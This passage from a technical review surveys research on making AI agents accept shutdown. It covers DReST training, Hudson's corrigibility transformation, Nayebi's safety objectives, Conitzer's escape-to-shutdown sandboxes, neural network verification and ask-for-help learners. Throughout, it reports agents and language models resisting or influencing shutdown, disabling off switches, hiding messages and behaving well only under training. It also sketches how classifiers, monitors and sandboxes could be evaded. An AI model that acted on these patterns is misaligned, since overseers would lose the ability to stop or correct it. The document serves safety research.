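Thornley had already answered a similar objection. He agrees that this reasoning fails for someone who refuses to pay $10 to protect their car, because they would rather lose $10 than the windscreen. A POST-agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but the owner still loses the coins.

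The loss might be smaller in practice, since Cullen and colleagues say that Thornley's argument needs only some randomness, not an even split. An agent that took the long run 90% of the time would collect 90.2 coins on average. Thornley also expects an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ to invest for the long term and be useful in the ordinary sense. Cullen and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

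Thorstad also doubts that developers need such a remedy, at least for preventing catastrophes, because an agent with some concern for people would treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that continuing is dangerous. He rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely, because networks learn features that carry over to similar situations. He writes that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. Thornley proposes POST for the case where such generalization fails, so how much developers should give up for it depends on how likely that failure is.

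### Paying to influence shutdown

Neutrality implies specific behavior that researchers can test for. Cullen and colleagues gave their small Llama model 100 prompts in which it could influence when a human overseer would shut it down. In their example, leaving the overseer alone yields 21 coins if the shutdown is early and 46 if it is late. Influencing the overseer lowers these amounts to 8 and 30, but raises the average from 23.5 to 24.5 because a late shutdown becomes much more likely. A neutral agent would never influence the overseer in this case, because doing so yields fewer coins whether the shutdown is early or late.

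The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer in 91% of the prompts, and the DReST model did so in 47%. The drop is substantial, but choosing at random between the two answers would give about 50%. On the training prompts, a model that has learned "don't give anything up to change the length" behaves just like one that has learned "choose at random between the two best-looking options". The results for new gridworlds don't distinguish the two either, because a random choice between lengths is correct there.

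The team later repeated the work with two larger open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A June 2026 post with the same title, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports that with DReST training, Qwen's average probability of paying to influence shutdown was 0.30 instead of 0.62, and Llama's was 0.23 instead of 0.42. Influencing shutdown remained the most likely choice in only 1% of the prompts for Qwen and in none for Llama.

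These models choose the right answer more often than not. But an agent with a 30% chance of interfering each time has about a 97% chance of interfering at least once in ten independent opportunities. Developers could nearly eliminate the interference in these prompts by making the agent always take its most likely option. However, this would also stop the agent from choosing at random between lengths, and DReST was meant to instil that random choice.

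Cullen and colleagues give two reasons to hope that the property will extend further. The condition is simple, and developers can reward it accurately because they can easily observe how long an agent runs. They plan to test whether it generalizes better than the alternatives. But the reward in CoinRun was accurate too, and the agents still learned to run to the right. Engineers can use Thornley's condition to check a finished policy by looking for any case in which the agent gives something up to influence its own shutdown. If they have trained the condition into a network, they still have to test how far from the training situations it holds.

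## Can a goal be designed so that pursuing it means accepting shutdown?

Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximizes expected DReST return is neutral about how long it runs. Other researchers have proved theorems of the same form about obedience, in which they construct a goal and show that the best policy for it accepts shutdown. These theorems hold whether engineers search for the policy with Q-learning, policy gradients or some other method.

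Such a goal is hard to design because an agent can achieve most goals better if nobody switches it off. Suppose a robot can do a job worth 10 points, but a person who sees it start will press the off switch, and a robot that stops gets 0. The robot can unplug the switch before starting, which loses 1 point but lets it finish the job with a total of 9. If the robot cannot ignore the switch, its best policy is to unplug the switch first.

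### Four changes to the goal

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a procedure for removing this incentive. It leaves the job as it is and changes what the robot earns for each action:

1. The engineers replace the reward for an action with the action's predicted long-run value under the original goal, and set the discount factor to 0. The new goal is *myopic*, which means that only the reward for the next action counts, so the robot has no reason to stay on for the sake of later rewards. Its behaviour does not change yet, because unplugging now pays 9 immediately and working pays 0.
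2. They let the robot reject a shutdown request at no cost, as part of any action. Working and rejecting is worth 10, so unplugging the switch would waste a point.
3. They pay the robot the value of rejecting whether or not it rejects. Working now pays 10 in either case, and the robot is indifferent between accepting and rejecting.
4. They add a small bonus δ, here 0.1, to every action that includes accepting requests.

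The reward for taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a and reject) + δ if the robot accepts requests

Q(s, a and reject) if it rejects them

where Q is the value under the original goal.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work, reject requests | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept requests | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, reject requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

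The robot's best choice is now to leave the switch plugged in, start the job and stop when the person presses the switch.

The robot gets the bonus for being willing to stop, even if nobody asks it to, so it gains nothing by provoking a shutdown. It would gain by provoking one if the engineers rewarded it for each shutdown. The bonus is the same for every task action, so its size does not affect which action the robot prefers.

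In an older proposal, utility indifference, an agent that shut down received the utility it had expected from continuing. This gave the agent an incentive to manipulate its own beliefs so that it expected high utility. Hudson avoids this by giving the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries the action out, so any change the action makes to the agent's beliefs or goal comes too late to affect the reward.

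### The theorem and its conditions

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if, in every situation, the set of best actions would be the same whether or not proper requests could change the agent's goal. A request is proper if it comes through a channel the designers chose. Shutdown counts as changing the agent's goal to one of shutting down.

The theorem shows that the transformed goal is corrigible whenever the original goal is *basic*, meaning that its rewards do not depend on what goal the agent has. A goal that rewards the agent for never changing its goal is not basic. Until the first proper request arrives, an agent following the best policy for the transformed goal also earns as much on the original task as one following the best policy for the original goal. This comparison requires that the world respond to both agents in the same way, apart from any chance that the goal survives an attempt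 to change it. It would fail if customers refused to deal with a robot that accepts shutdown, although Hudson thinks people are more likely to cooperate with such a robot.

Another condition is that the agent must lose something by preventing requests. If the robot could unplug the switch without losing anything, unplugging and accepting would also yield 10.1, and the goal would give it no reason to prefer either action. Hudson advises designers to build a request channel that the agent can't disrupt without a loss.

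The transformation therefore does not solve the problem of the box on the button. If the robot could reject every shutdown, fetching the box would still be worth more than taking the corridor. The transformed goal so ranks the button route first, and the robot disables its off switch on the way. The goal is still corrigible by Hudson's definition, because the robot would take the same route if the switch had never worked.

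Safe interruptibility works through the update rule instead of the reward, and the agent cannot refuse an interruption once it begins. Hudson's agent can refuse, but its goal rewards it for accepting. The result therefore does not depend on the update rule leaving anything out, and the agent can know all about its off switch. But the trained agent has a working way to refuse shutdown, so its safety depends on how well it has learned the goal.

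Hudson also extends the theorem to agents that build other agents. A robot with a corrigible goal might build a helper that resists shutdown, because such a helper gets more done. In the extended version, the robot can reject requests to its helpers, and to any helpers they build, as freely as requests to itself. It gets a penalty for creating a helper that is not corrigible in the same sense. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such helpers, and Hudson describes this model as stylized.

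### Estimating the value of rejection

In most tasks nobody can calculate the value of rejecting, so a second part of the network has to estimate it. Some errors in this estimate are harmless because the rewards for accepting and rejecting both use the same estimate. The reward for accepting is therefore always 0.1 higher, however wrong the estimate is.

Estimation errors can still change which task action the network values most. If it underestimates the value of working at 9.4 and overestimates the value of unplugging the switch at 9.6, the robot unplugs the switch. The robot accepts shutdown requests while doing so, but nobody can send it any.

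The estimate also needs data, and a robot that always accepts requests stops getting any on what happens when it rejects them. Hudson suggests making it occasionally reject requests during training. The robot can also learn from the steps on which nobody sends a request, since accepting and rejecting then have the same result.

### Two gridworlds

Hudson tested the transformation in a version of the off-switch warehouse with two shutdown tiles on the way to the goal. Each tile sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. One sends proper requests, which the agent can reject, and the other sends improper ones. The agent can disable either tile by pressing a button, and it should disable only the one that sends improper requests.

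The agents first practised on 512 episodes in which they rejected shutdown, then trained for 1,024 episodes of reinforcement learning. The table covers tests with both tiles switched on and gives percentages of 64 training runs.

| Training | Accepted proper shutdown | Rejected proper shutdown | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 |
| 128 points for accepting a shutdown | 9.4 | 75.0 | 10.9 |
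| No ability to reject | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| Transformed goal | 89.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown about as often as the tile requested it. Most agents that could not reject a request learned to disable the tile, as the unplugged switch example would suggest.

The most informative agents were those that would earn 128 points for accepting a shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal. One could prove in a line that the best policy for this reward accepts shutdown. But three-quarters of the trained agents rejected the request, because training had not found that policy.

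In the other gridworld, an agent collects fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Hudson trained 32 agents of each type and tested them on 1,024 random layouts at each of three densities of fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted a request in 95% to 98% of test episodes, compared with about 5% for agents with the ordinary reward. Agents that could not reject requests picked far less fruit under supervision, which kept them from receiving requests.

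These results show that small networks can learn a transformed goal. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations, because the shutdown tests used the same four set-ups as the training, and the fruit layouts were new arrangements of familiar objects. Hudson has not proved that training converges to the best policy for the transformed goal, and lists such a proof as future work.

### Five objectives in order of priority

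*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead gives safety objectives more weight than the task. An assistant and a person play a short game. The assistant can act at once and disable the off switch, wait for the person's approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person replies "on" or "off". The assistant can also send the person messages.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are invented, and they meet Nayebi's conditions when the smallest possible penalty for impact is 0.5.

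| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, otherwise minus the change | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of other goals remains as achievable as before, down to −1 | 5 |
| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

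The weights make deference decisive. At worst, an assistant that waits also lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task, for a total of

10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2

At best, an assistant that acts alone is truthful, has no impact and does the task perfectly:

−10 + 6 + 1 = −3

Waiting is better by at least 1 point, so no policy that ever acts alone can be the best. Nayebi uses the same argument to show that lying and avoidable impact are never worthwhile. In the one-round game, every best policy therefore waits, leaves the switch working, is truthful and has the least possible impact. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can.

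This result is exact but narrow. In the game, the person's "off" takes effect automatically, so the theorem shows that the assistant gives the person the chance to stop it, but not that it would obey if it could refuse. The best policy also asks for approval before every action, which would make a warehouse robot very slow.

It also does not make the assistant beneficial. If the person approves everything, the assistant may carry out an action worth −2 when shutting down would have been worth −1. Nayebi proves that the one-round policy has a value of at least zero if the person is vigilant and shutdown is safe, as Carey and Everitt require. The corresponding bound for several rounds guarantees this only if every round has the maximum task value and there is no error.

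### How much error the bound allows

Engineers would have to train a network to estimate the five scores, then train a policy to maximize the estimates. Nayebi proves a bound for this case:

probability of a violation ≤ C · (planning error + 4 · model error)

A violation means acting without approval, lying, or having an avoidable impact. C depends on the margins by which good behaviour wins. With the weights above, the margins are 1 point for waiting, 5 for truthfulness and 0.5 for low impact, so

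C = 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2

If both errors are 0.01, the probability of a violation is at most 3.2 × 0.05, or 16%.

The core of the proof is that if acting alone lowers the score by at least 1 point, a policy that does so with probability p scores at least p points less than the best policy. A policy within 0.01 of the best true score therefore acts alone at most 1% of the time. But engineers can only compare policies by their estimated scores. If no estimate is off by more than 0.01, a policy within 0.01 of the best estimated score is within 0.03 of the best true score.

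The weights also multiply the errors. They add up to 29, so keeping the model error to at most 0.01 requires each of the five estimates to be within about 0.0003 of the correct value. Scaling up all the weights would increase the margins and the errors in the same proportion.

Over several rounds the bound becomes much weaker, because its formula contains the sum

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …

with one term for each round. Unless the engineers clip the rewards, the conditions also require a discount factor γ below 1/3. At γ = 0.3, the sum is about 176 for five rounds and about 73,000 for ten. A guarantee for ten rounds that is better than a coin toss would then need errors of a few millionths or less.

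### Average error and worst-case error

According to Nayebi's abstract, the guarantee holds if each score is learned to a mean squared error of ε. The theorems make a much stronger assumption, that the estimated total is within the model error of the true total for *every* possible history of the game. They specify no distribution over which to average this error. Only the planning error is averaged, over the histories that the assistant and the person actually produce.

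A small average error can hide a complete failure. Suppose the engineers test the deference estimate on a million cases, and it is perfect on all but 100 of them, where it is wrong by 1. The mean squared error is

(100 × 1² + 999,900 × 0²) / 1,000,000 = 0.0001

The 100 cases might be the only ones in which a person wants to stop the robot. The correct deference scores are +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone. If each estimate is off by 1, both can come out as 0, and waiting then no longer scores higher than acting alone.

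The engineers would need a mean squared error of at most 10⁻¹⁰ to be sure, from the average alone, that no error among a million equally common cases exceeds 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.0001 does establish that errors of 0.1 or more occur in at most 1% of cases, but only if cases come up as often as they did in the test. Training the policy can make the large errors more common, because maximizing estimated scores favors actions whose estimates are too high.

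The planning error has a similar limitation. Moving the robot to another building or giving it a different operator changes how often each history occurs, so a policy with a small shortfall before the change may have a large one afterward. The bound would still be true, but to use it the engineers would have to establish the shortfall again.

Nayebi also considers what an inspector could verify after an attacker has altered the agent. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions, because such a program could also decide whether an arbitrary computer program ever halts. Nayebi proposes using simulations to check the agent over a fixed number of steps. The test in the proof declares an agent safe if its estimated violation rate is below 1/4, so an agent that violates the conditions in one run in ten would usually pass.

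Nayebi first presented the framework as implementable and suggested ways to obtain each score from a language model, such as using the probability of a stop token as the deference score. But the 2026 workshop version of the paper describes the work as a formal solution that is not ready to apply to current language models, and leaves learning the five scores to future research.

### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

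Hudson and Nayebi both try to avoid giving an agent a reason to switch itself off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) instead develops an earlier proposal by others to make being shut down the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as the engineers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability can get out and press the button. For example, the engineers might publish a web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gains unrestricted access to the internet, or persuades a person to visit the page, can then shut itself down. A weaker AI can't escape, so it does the useful work.

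Conitzer sketches a proof that people following this plan would never create a dangerous AI. It has four assumptions, which hold for every dangerous level of ability:

- Some lower level of ability is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- The developers build and evaluate an AI between these two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI, given its goal, immediately escapes and presses the button.
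- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Therefore, before the developers could build a dangerous AI, they would have built one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped there.

The third assumption is that the AI correctly pursues the goal its designers gave it. Hudson's and Nayebi's theorems need a similar assumption, but Conitzer states it explicitly and gives reasons it might be false. An AI that has learned to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown until it has finished the secondary task, perhaps making major changes to the world along the way. Training might also produce an AI that appears to pursue the right goal in every evaluation but not elsewhere.

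The assumption is especially demanding because it concerns the moment when an AI first becomes able to escape the real inner sandbox, a position no earlier AI could have reached. Developers could let it practise in easier sandboxes, but the habit of pressing the button would again have to generalize to the real one.

### Near-optimal where it matters

These proofs all assume an agent that already pursues the designed goal well. They are still useful. Better training on the original warehouse reward would not give the robot a reason to keep its off switch working, but Hudson's theorem shows that a robot can have a goal for which the best policy does the same work without giving anything up to avoid shutdown. If engineers can train a robot on such a goal, improving its training should make it less likely to resist shutdown.

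None of the proofs shows that training will produce such a robot. The designed goal could misgeneralize, as the goal in CoinRun did. For example, a robot could learn most of Hudson's goal but not its myopia. Suppose the robot also counts the reward for its next step, at a discount factor of 0.9, and expects to earn about 10 points there if it keeps running. Rejecting a shutdown is then worth 10 + 9 = 19 to it, while accepting is worth 10.1. Training would penalize rejections wherever requests came up, but the robot might still reject a request in a situation that training did not cover.

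A robot can therefore have a high average score and still ignore shutdown requests. If people send a request in one episode out of 10,000, and the robot loses 10 points for ignoring it, ignoring every request lowers its average score by only 0.001 points per episode. Hudson's bonus helps because the robot loses it on every action that includes rejecting requests, even when nobody sends one, so the robot has many chances during training to learn to accept them. It has far fewer chances to learn not to disable the switch, since training can penalize only the methods that the robot tries.

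## Can a guarantee be proved for the trained network itself?

An engineer who cannot prove that training will produce the right policy can examine the trained network instead. The network is then a fixed formula, and *verification* means proving that the formula never gives a forbidden output for any input in a stated set. Another approach is to use a learner that asks a person for help when unsure, so that a bound on its behaviour holds while it is still learning.

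### A proof for a network with two neurons

Suppose a robot's network receives a single number x, which measures how crowded the corridor is, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). It has two internal units, or neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − x)

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. The network's output is the margin by which leaving the off switch alone scores higher than disabling it:

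margin = 1 − 0.5 · h₁ − 0.3 · h₂

The robot leaves the switch alone if the margin is positive. Testing a thousand values of x would leave gaps between them, but *interval bounds* cover every value at once. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 stays between −1 and 1, so h₁ stays between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂. The margin therefore cannot fall below

1 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2

This proves that the robot never disables the switch for any x in the range.

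If the formula for the margin starts with 0.7 instead of 1, the bound is −0.1, which doesn't show that the margin is always positive. The true minimum is 0.2, when x is 1. The bound is too low because it is calculated as if both neurons could reach 1 together, but h₁ reaches 1 only in a full corridor and h₂ only in an empty one.

One remedy, *branch and bound*, is to split the range and treat each part separately. For x up to 0.5, h₁ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For x from 0.5 upwards, h₂ is at most 0.5 and the margin is at least 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.05. Both bounds are positive, so the proof succeeds. Another remedy is to keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Here h₁ is never greater than x, and h₂ equals 1 − x, so the margin is at least

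0.7 − 0.5x − 0.3(1 − x) = 0.4 − 0.2x

which is never below 0.2. This *linear bound* finds the exact minimum without any splitting.

In a large network, thousands of neurons may be either zero or active, and n such neurons can give up to 2ⁿ cases. Knowing how the network works can reduce the search. An engineer who has worked out that h₁ responds to crowded corridors and h₂ to quiet ones would know to split the range in the middle. If the engineer is mistaken, the split wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the bounds must still hold in every part.

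### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on a main set of 3,373 tasks. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. Each tool ran on a single rented machine. The table shows some of the tasks.

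| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The controller stays within a safe region | About 1.5 minutes |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | The label is the same throughout a box of inputs | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable for stated ranges of positions and speeds | 116 seconds |
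| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to between one and all pixel values | 20 minutes on average |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It proved the property in 1,982 tasks and found a counterexample in 1,182, together 94% of the total. That figure overstates the tool's ability, because almost a third of the tasks used the tiny sentence classifier and only 18 used the network with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers have the same basic design as language models, but their designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced a standard component so that the tools could handle them. One of the language models that Africa and Holmes trained has more than 200 times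 as many parameters as the largest network in the competition.

Verification takes a lot of computing time even when engineers train a network to be easy to verify. Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 proofs. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and those alone took about 830 hours of computing. One classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but for only 66.0% could the tool prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed by 2/255. For changes of 8/255, the best classifier's accuracy was about 58%, and the tool could certify about 35% of the images.

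Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round numbers, which can matter when a margin is close to zero. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would be especially useful for tools like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Vibecheck settled 3,108 tasks and is not on the list of tools with incorrect results.

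Most of the properties concern a single decision, but a robot has to leave its off switch alone thousands of times in a row. The safety certificates in the table cover the whole sequence of decisions. A certificate is a network that marks out a region of states. The verifier has to prove that the region contains no forbidden state and that, from every state in it, the controller's next action leads to another state in the region. A controller that starts in the region then stays there forever. For the warehouse robot, the region might contain every state in which the switch works and the robot is not on the button's tile.

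Such a proof also needs a model of how the world responds to the controller. In a related drone task, this model is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. The proof covers the real drone only if somebody also bounds the approximation error.

### Writing down "does not resist shutdown"

In the two-neuron example, the set of inputs was an interval and the forbidden output was a margin of zero or less. For a language model that runs commands on a company's computers, both are much harder to define.

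The set of inputs would have to include every conversation and every state of the computers in which somebody might shut the model down. Current methods are far from this, as the sentence classifier shows. Its designers generated rewordings of sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and used another network to convert each rewording into a list of numbers. They drew the smallest box around those lists, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout the box. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the network that converts sentences into numbers.

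The forbidden outputs are no easier to list. A command that deletes a scheduled job might be routine maintenance, or it might remove the timer that was going to shut the model down, and its text could be the same in both cases. So the specification would have to describe the computer that runs the command and, if the model sends messages, the people who read them. A model could also resist shutdown through twenty commands, each harmless on its own.

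Engineers could train a classifier to recognise resistance, then verify the model and the classifier together. One set of tasks in the competition works this way. A network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the request. If the second network's estimate is wrong, the proof can succeed even though the picture shows the vehicle at the wrong distance. Similarly, a proof that the classifier never reports resistance could succeed even though the model resists, if the classifier fails to recognise it.

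Narrower properties are more practical to prove. A specification format introduced in 2026 can describe several runs of the same network, so an engineer could use it to ask whether adding a shutdown signal to a small controller's input ever raises its score for pressing the button. Proof that it never does would be a useful guarantee for a robot with a few sensors.

A complete proof of this kind establishes claim (b), about what the policy does, but not claim (c), about its objective. Suppose a faulty sensor sends the value 1.5 to the two-neuron network that starts with 0.7. Then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0, the margin is −0.3, and the robot disables its switch. The proof for the range from 0 to 1 is still correct, but it can't be used to predict what happens at 1.5.

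However, the proof holds whatever the network's objective is, so even a deceptively aligned network cannot disable the switch on any input in the set.

### A learner that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee for a learner that imitates a person, the *demonstrator*, such as an experienced operator who steers the warehouse robot. The learner keeps a list of candidate models of how the demonstrator acts, each with a weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

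At each step the learner does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It acts with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

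Suppose the learner has kept two models of the operator:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Press the button | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask the operator | – | – | 0.3 |

If model A is correct, model B cannot make the robot press the button. It can only make the robot ask more often.

If the learner has kept the correct model, the probability that it chooses a given action itself is at most the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. It also hands the choice to the demonstrator with probability θ, so its total probability of taking the action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. For example, if θ is 0.3 and the operator would press the button once in 1,000 times, the robot presses it with probability at most 1.3 in 1,000, and this probability is zero if the operator would never press it.

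Let w be the correct model's initial weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner always keeps the correct model with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also limit how often it asks. With m possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

(m/α³) · (24/w + 12)

Because this is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking. Another theorem bounds the probability of any event over a given number of steps in terms of how likely the event would have been if the demonstrator had acted throughout.

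Unlike safe interruptibility, this guarantee covers the learner's behaviour from the first step. It also allows worlds where mistakes are permanent. It depends on three assumptions:

- The correct model of the demonstrator is on the list. Researchers call this *realizability*.
- The designers set α below w, which they can only estimate.
- The world and the demonstrator respond in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator took an action.

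The demonstrator must also stay available indefinitely. The learner is only as safe as the person it imitates, so a demonstrator who disables off switches would teach it to do the same.

The numerical bounds are extremely weak. With w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and four actions, the learner has at least a 99% chance of always keeping the correct model, but the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 10¹⁶. The learner could ask the demonstrator at every step for about ten quadrillion steps without exceeding that limit. Over 100 steps, the theorem about unlikely events gives a nontrivial bound only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is so small that its decimal expansion starts with about two million zeros.

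In a simulation, the learner did far better than the bounds suggest. Cohen and colleagues gave it about half a million models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked the travel agent an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation, and no client left in any run.

### Does a deep network inherit the bound?

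Cohen announced the result under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). A candidate model could itself be an optimizer, predicting the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction would serve its own objective. The learner is protected as long as it has also kept the correct model. But developers train AI systems by adjusting the weights of a single network, not by considering every candidate model.

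In the discussion under the post, one commenter proposed training a single network to ask for help in a similar way. It would practise in artificial worlds, earning 0 for asking and

1 − (1 − δ) · max (p + ε)/(q + ε)

for a prediction. Here p is the predicted probability of an outcome, q is its true probability, the maximum is over all outcomes, and δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while giving a 50% chance to something impossible earns 1 − 0.9 × 51 = −44.9. The best policy for this reward asks unless it is very sure.

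One of the researchers who introduced the term "inner alignment" objected that nothing guarantees the trained network will pursue this reward. Cohen's learner stores the correct model separately, and that model can block any action. A single network has no separately stored correct model, so the theorem can't rely on one to block actions.

The commenter replied that developers can measure how often the network fails. If it runs without a failure in n artificial worlds, each for as long as the planned deployment, the probability of a failure in another such world is roughly 1/n at most. The critic answered that a network could behave well in training and change once it recognised the real world, for instance from news that somebody had factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knows. The commenter responded that a network cannot recognise the real world if that world is just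 another draw from the same distribution as the artificial ones. The critic doubted that this condition could hold for any competitive system, which would need real data. They eventually agreed that the difficulty lay in the assumption of realizability.

Developers could instead train many networks and have the system ask whenever they disagree. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski works out how many training runs this would take. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe network, ten runs would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of producing at least one, and 44 runs would have a 99% chance. But networks from the same training process tend to make the same mistakes. If their failures coincided completely, 44 runs would be no better than one. Cohen agreed that the errors of such networks may be correlated and said he claimed a solution only for idealized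 Bayesian reasoning.

Other objections apply even to the ideal learner. Suppose there are N equally plausible models, and each wrong one makes a single false prediction, at a different time from the others. The learner then needs a separate question to expose each wrong model, so the number of questions grows with N. Cohen expects many wrong models to make their false predictions at the same important moments, so one question would eliminate many of them. Another commenter sketched an algorithm for predictable demonstrators that needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/w questions, where ε now stands for the total initial weight of the harmful models. If ε is ten times w, the number of questions is easily manageable. A critic thought ε/w might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and nobody in the discussion could calculate it.

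Demski considers the timing of the questions the most serious problem. A harmful model can control when the learner asks for help by disagreeing, even though it can't control the action. A self-driving car might hand over control in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Keeping the learner in a safe place until it has finished asking does not solve this, because there is no usable limit on how long the asking would take.

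### Agreement among trained models

A later method can be applied to existing language models and does not require a correct model of anybody. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), Kalai, Kalai and Zamir combine k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, without knowing which ones. A randomly chosen model writes a candidate answer, and every model calculates the probability that it would have written the same text. The system releases the answer with probability

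(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects R candidates in a row, it gives no answer.

Suppose a system uses three models, two of which are safe. If they give an answer probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, the system releases it with probability 0.025/0.03 = 83%, the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If one model has hidden a message in its answer and gives that answer a probability of 0.09, while the other two each give it 0.0001, the system releases it only 0.3% of the time.

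Kalai and colleagues prove that the combined system's probability of giving an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. If R is 10 and the two safest of three models each give an unsafe answer once in a million, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a step that identifies and excludes unsafe models.

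This guarantee covers the behaviour of real trained networks, but it assumes that some of them are safe. If all three models had learned to resist shutdown from similar text, their agreement would offer no protection. The bound also covers only one prompt at a time, so risks add up over a long task. Even harmless language models often assign very different probabilities to the same long answer, and the system then mostly gives no answer.

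### What a theory of learned objectives would need

Cohen's theorem and consensus sampling limit the harm that a model with a bad objective can do, but they do not show which objectives training produces. Demski sees the central problem as the lack of an argument connecting the training objective to the objective of an optimizer that arises inside the network. He thinks researchers spend too much effort rebutting particular stories about how such an optimizer might arise. Refuting one story does not show that an optimizer won't arise in some other way.

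A formal theory would first have to define what it rules out. Demski calls a definition *tight* if it covers every dangerous case, even if it also covers harmless ones, because ruling out everything it covers is then enough for safety. He suggests several candidates:

- *Errors in new situations.* A strong enough limit on these would rule out dangerous behaviour without any reference to goals. The theory might also have to weight errors by their importance, since a low average can hide critical ones.
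- *Heavy computation while the network is in use.* This would catch a network that makes elaborate plans, but it is unclear whether all dangerous networks do.
- *An explicit representation of a goal.* This may not be tight either, since the warehouse robot can head for the button with nothing but a table of values.

The theory would then have to prove that training is very unlikely to produce anything that meets the definition. Favouring simple networks might help if a network with its own goal is always more complicated than one without, but Demski knows of no way to prove this. A network that predicts what people write already has to describe goals and plans, so pursuing a goal of its own may add very little complexity. A short piece of extra code may even be enough to turn any harmless program into a harmful one.

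Favouring fast programs doesn't clearly help either. The fastest program might look up each answer in a table, but the table would need an entry for every possible input. A limit on program size would therefore favour compact methods, including the search and planning methods that the theory is meant to exclude. A stricter limit on running time might only delay the harm. A program that controls traffic for years could spread a harmful computation over those years, doing so little of it at a time that it never exceeds the limit.

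## What can tests of a finished model establish?

No verification tool can yet handle a large language model, so developers test the model instead. They record what it does in a sample of situations where someone asks it to shut down. The results are direct evidence for claim (b), about what the policy does in a stated class of situations, regardless of how the developers trained it.

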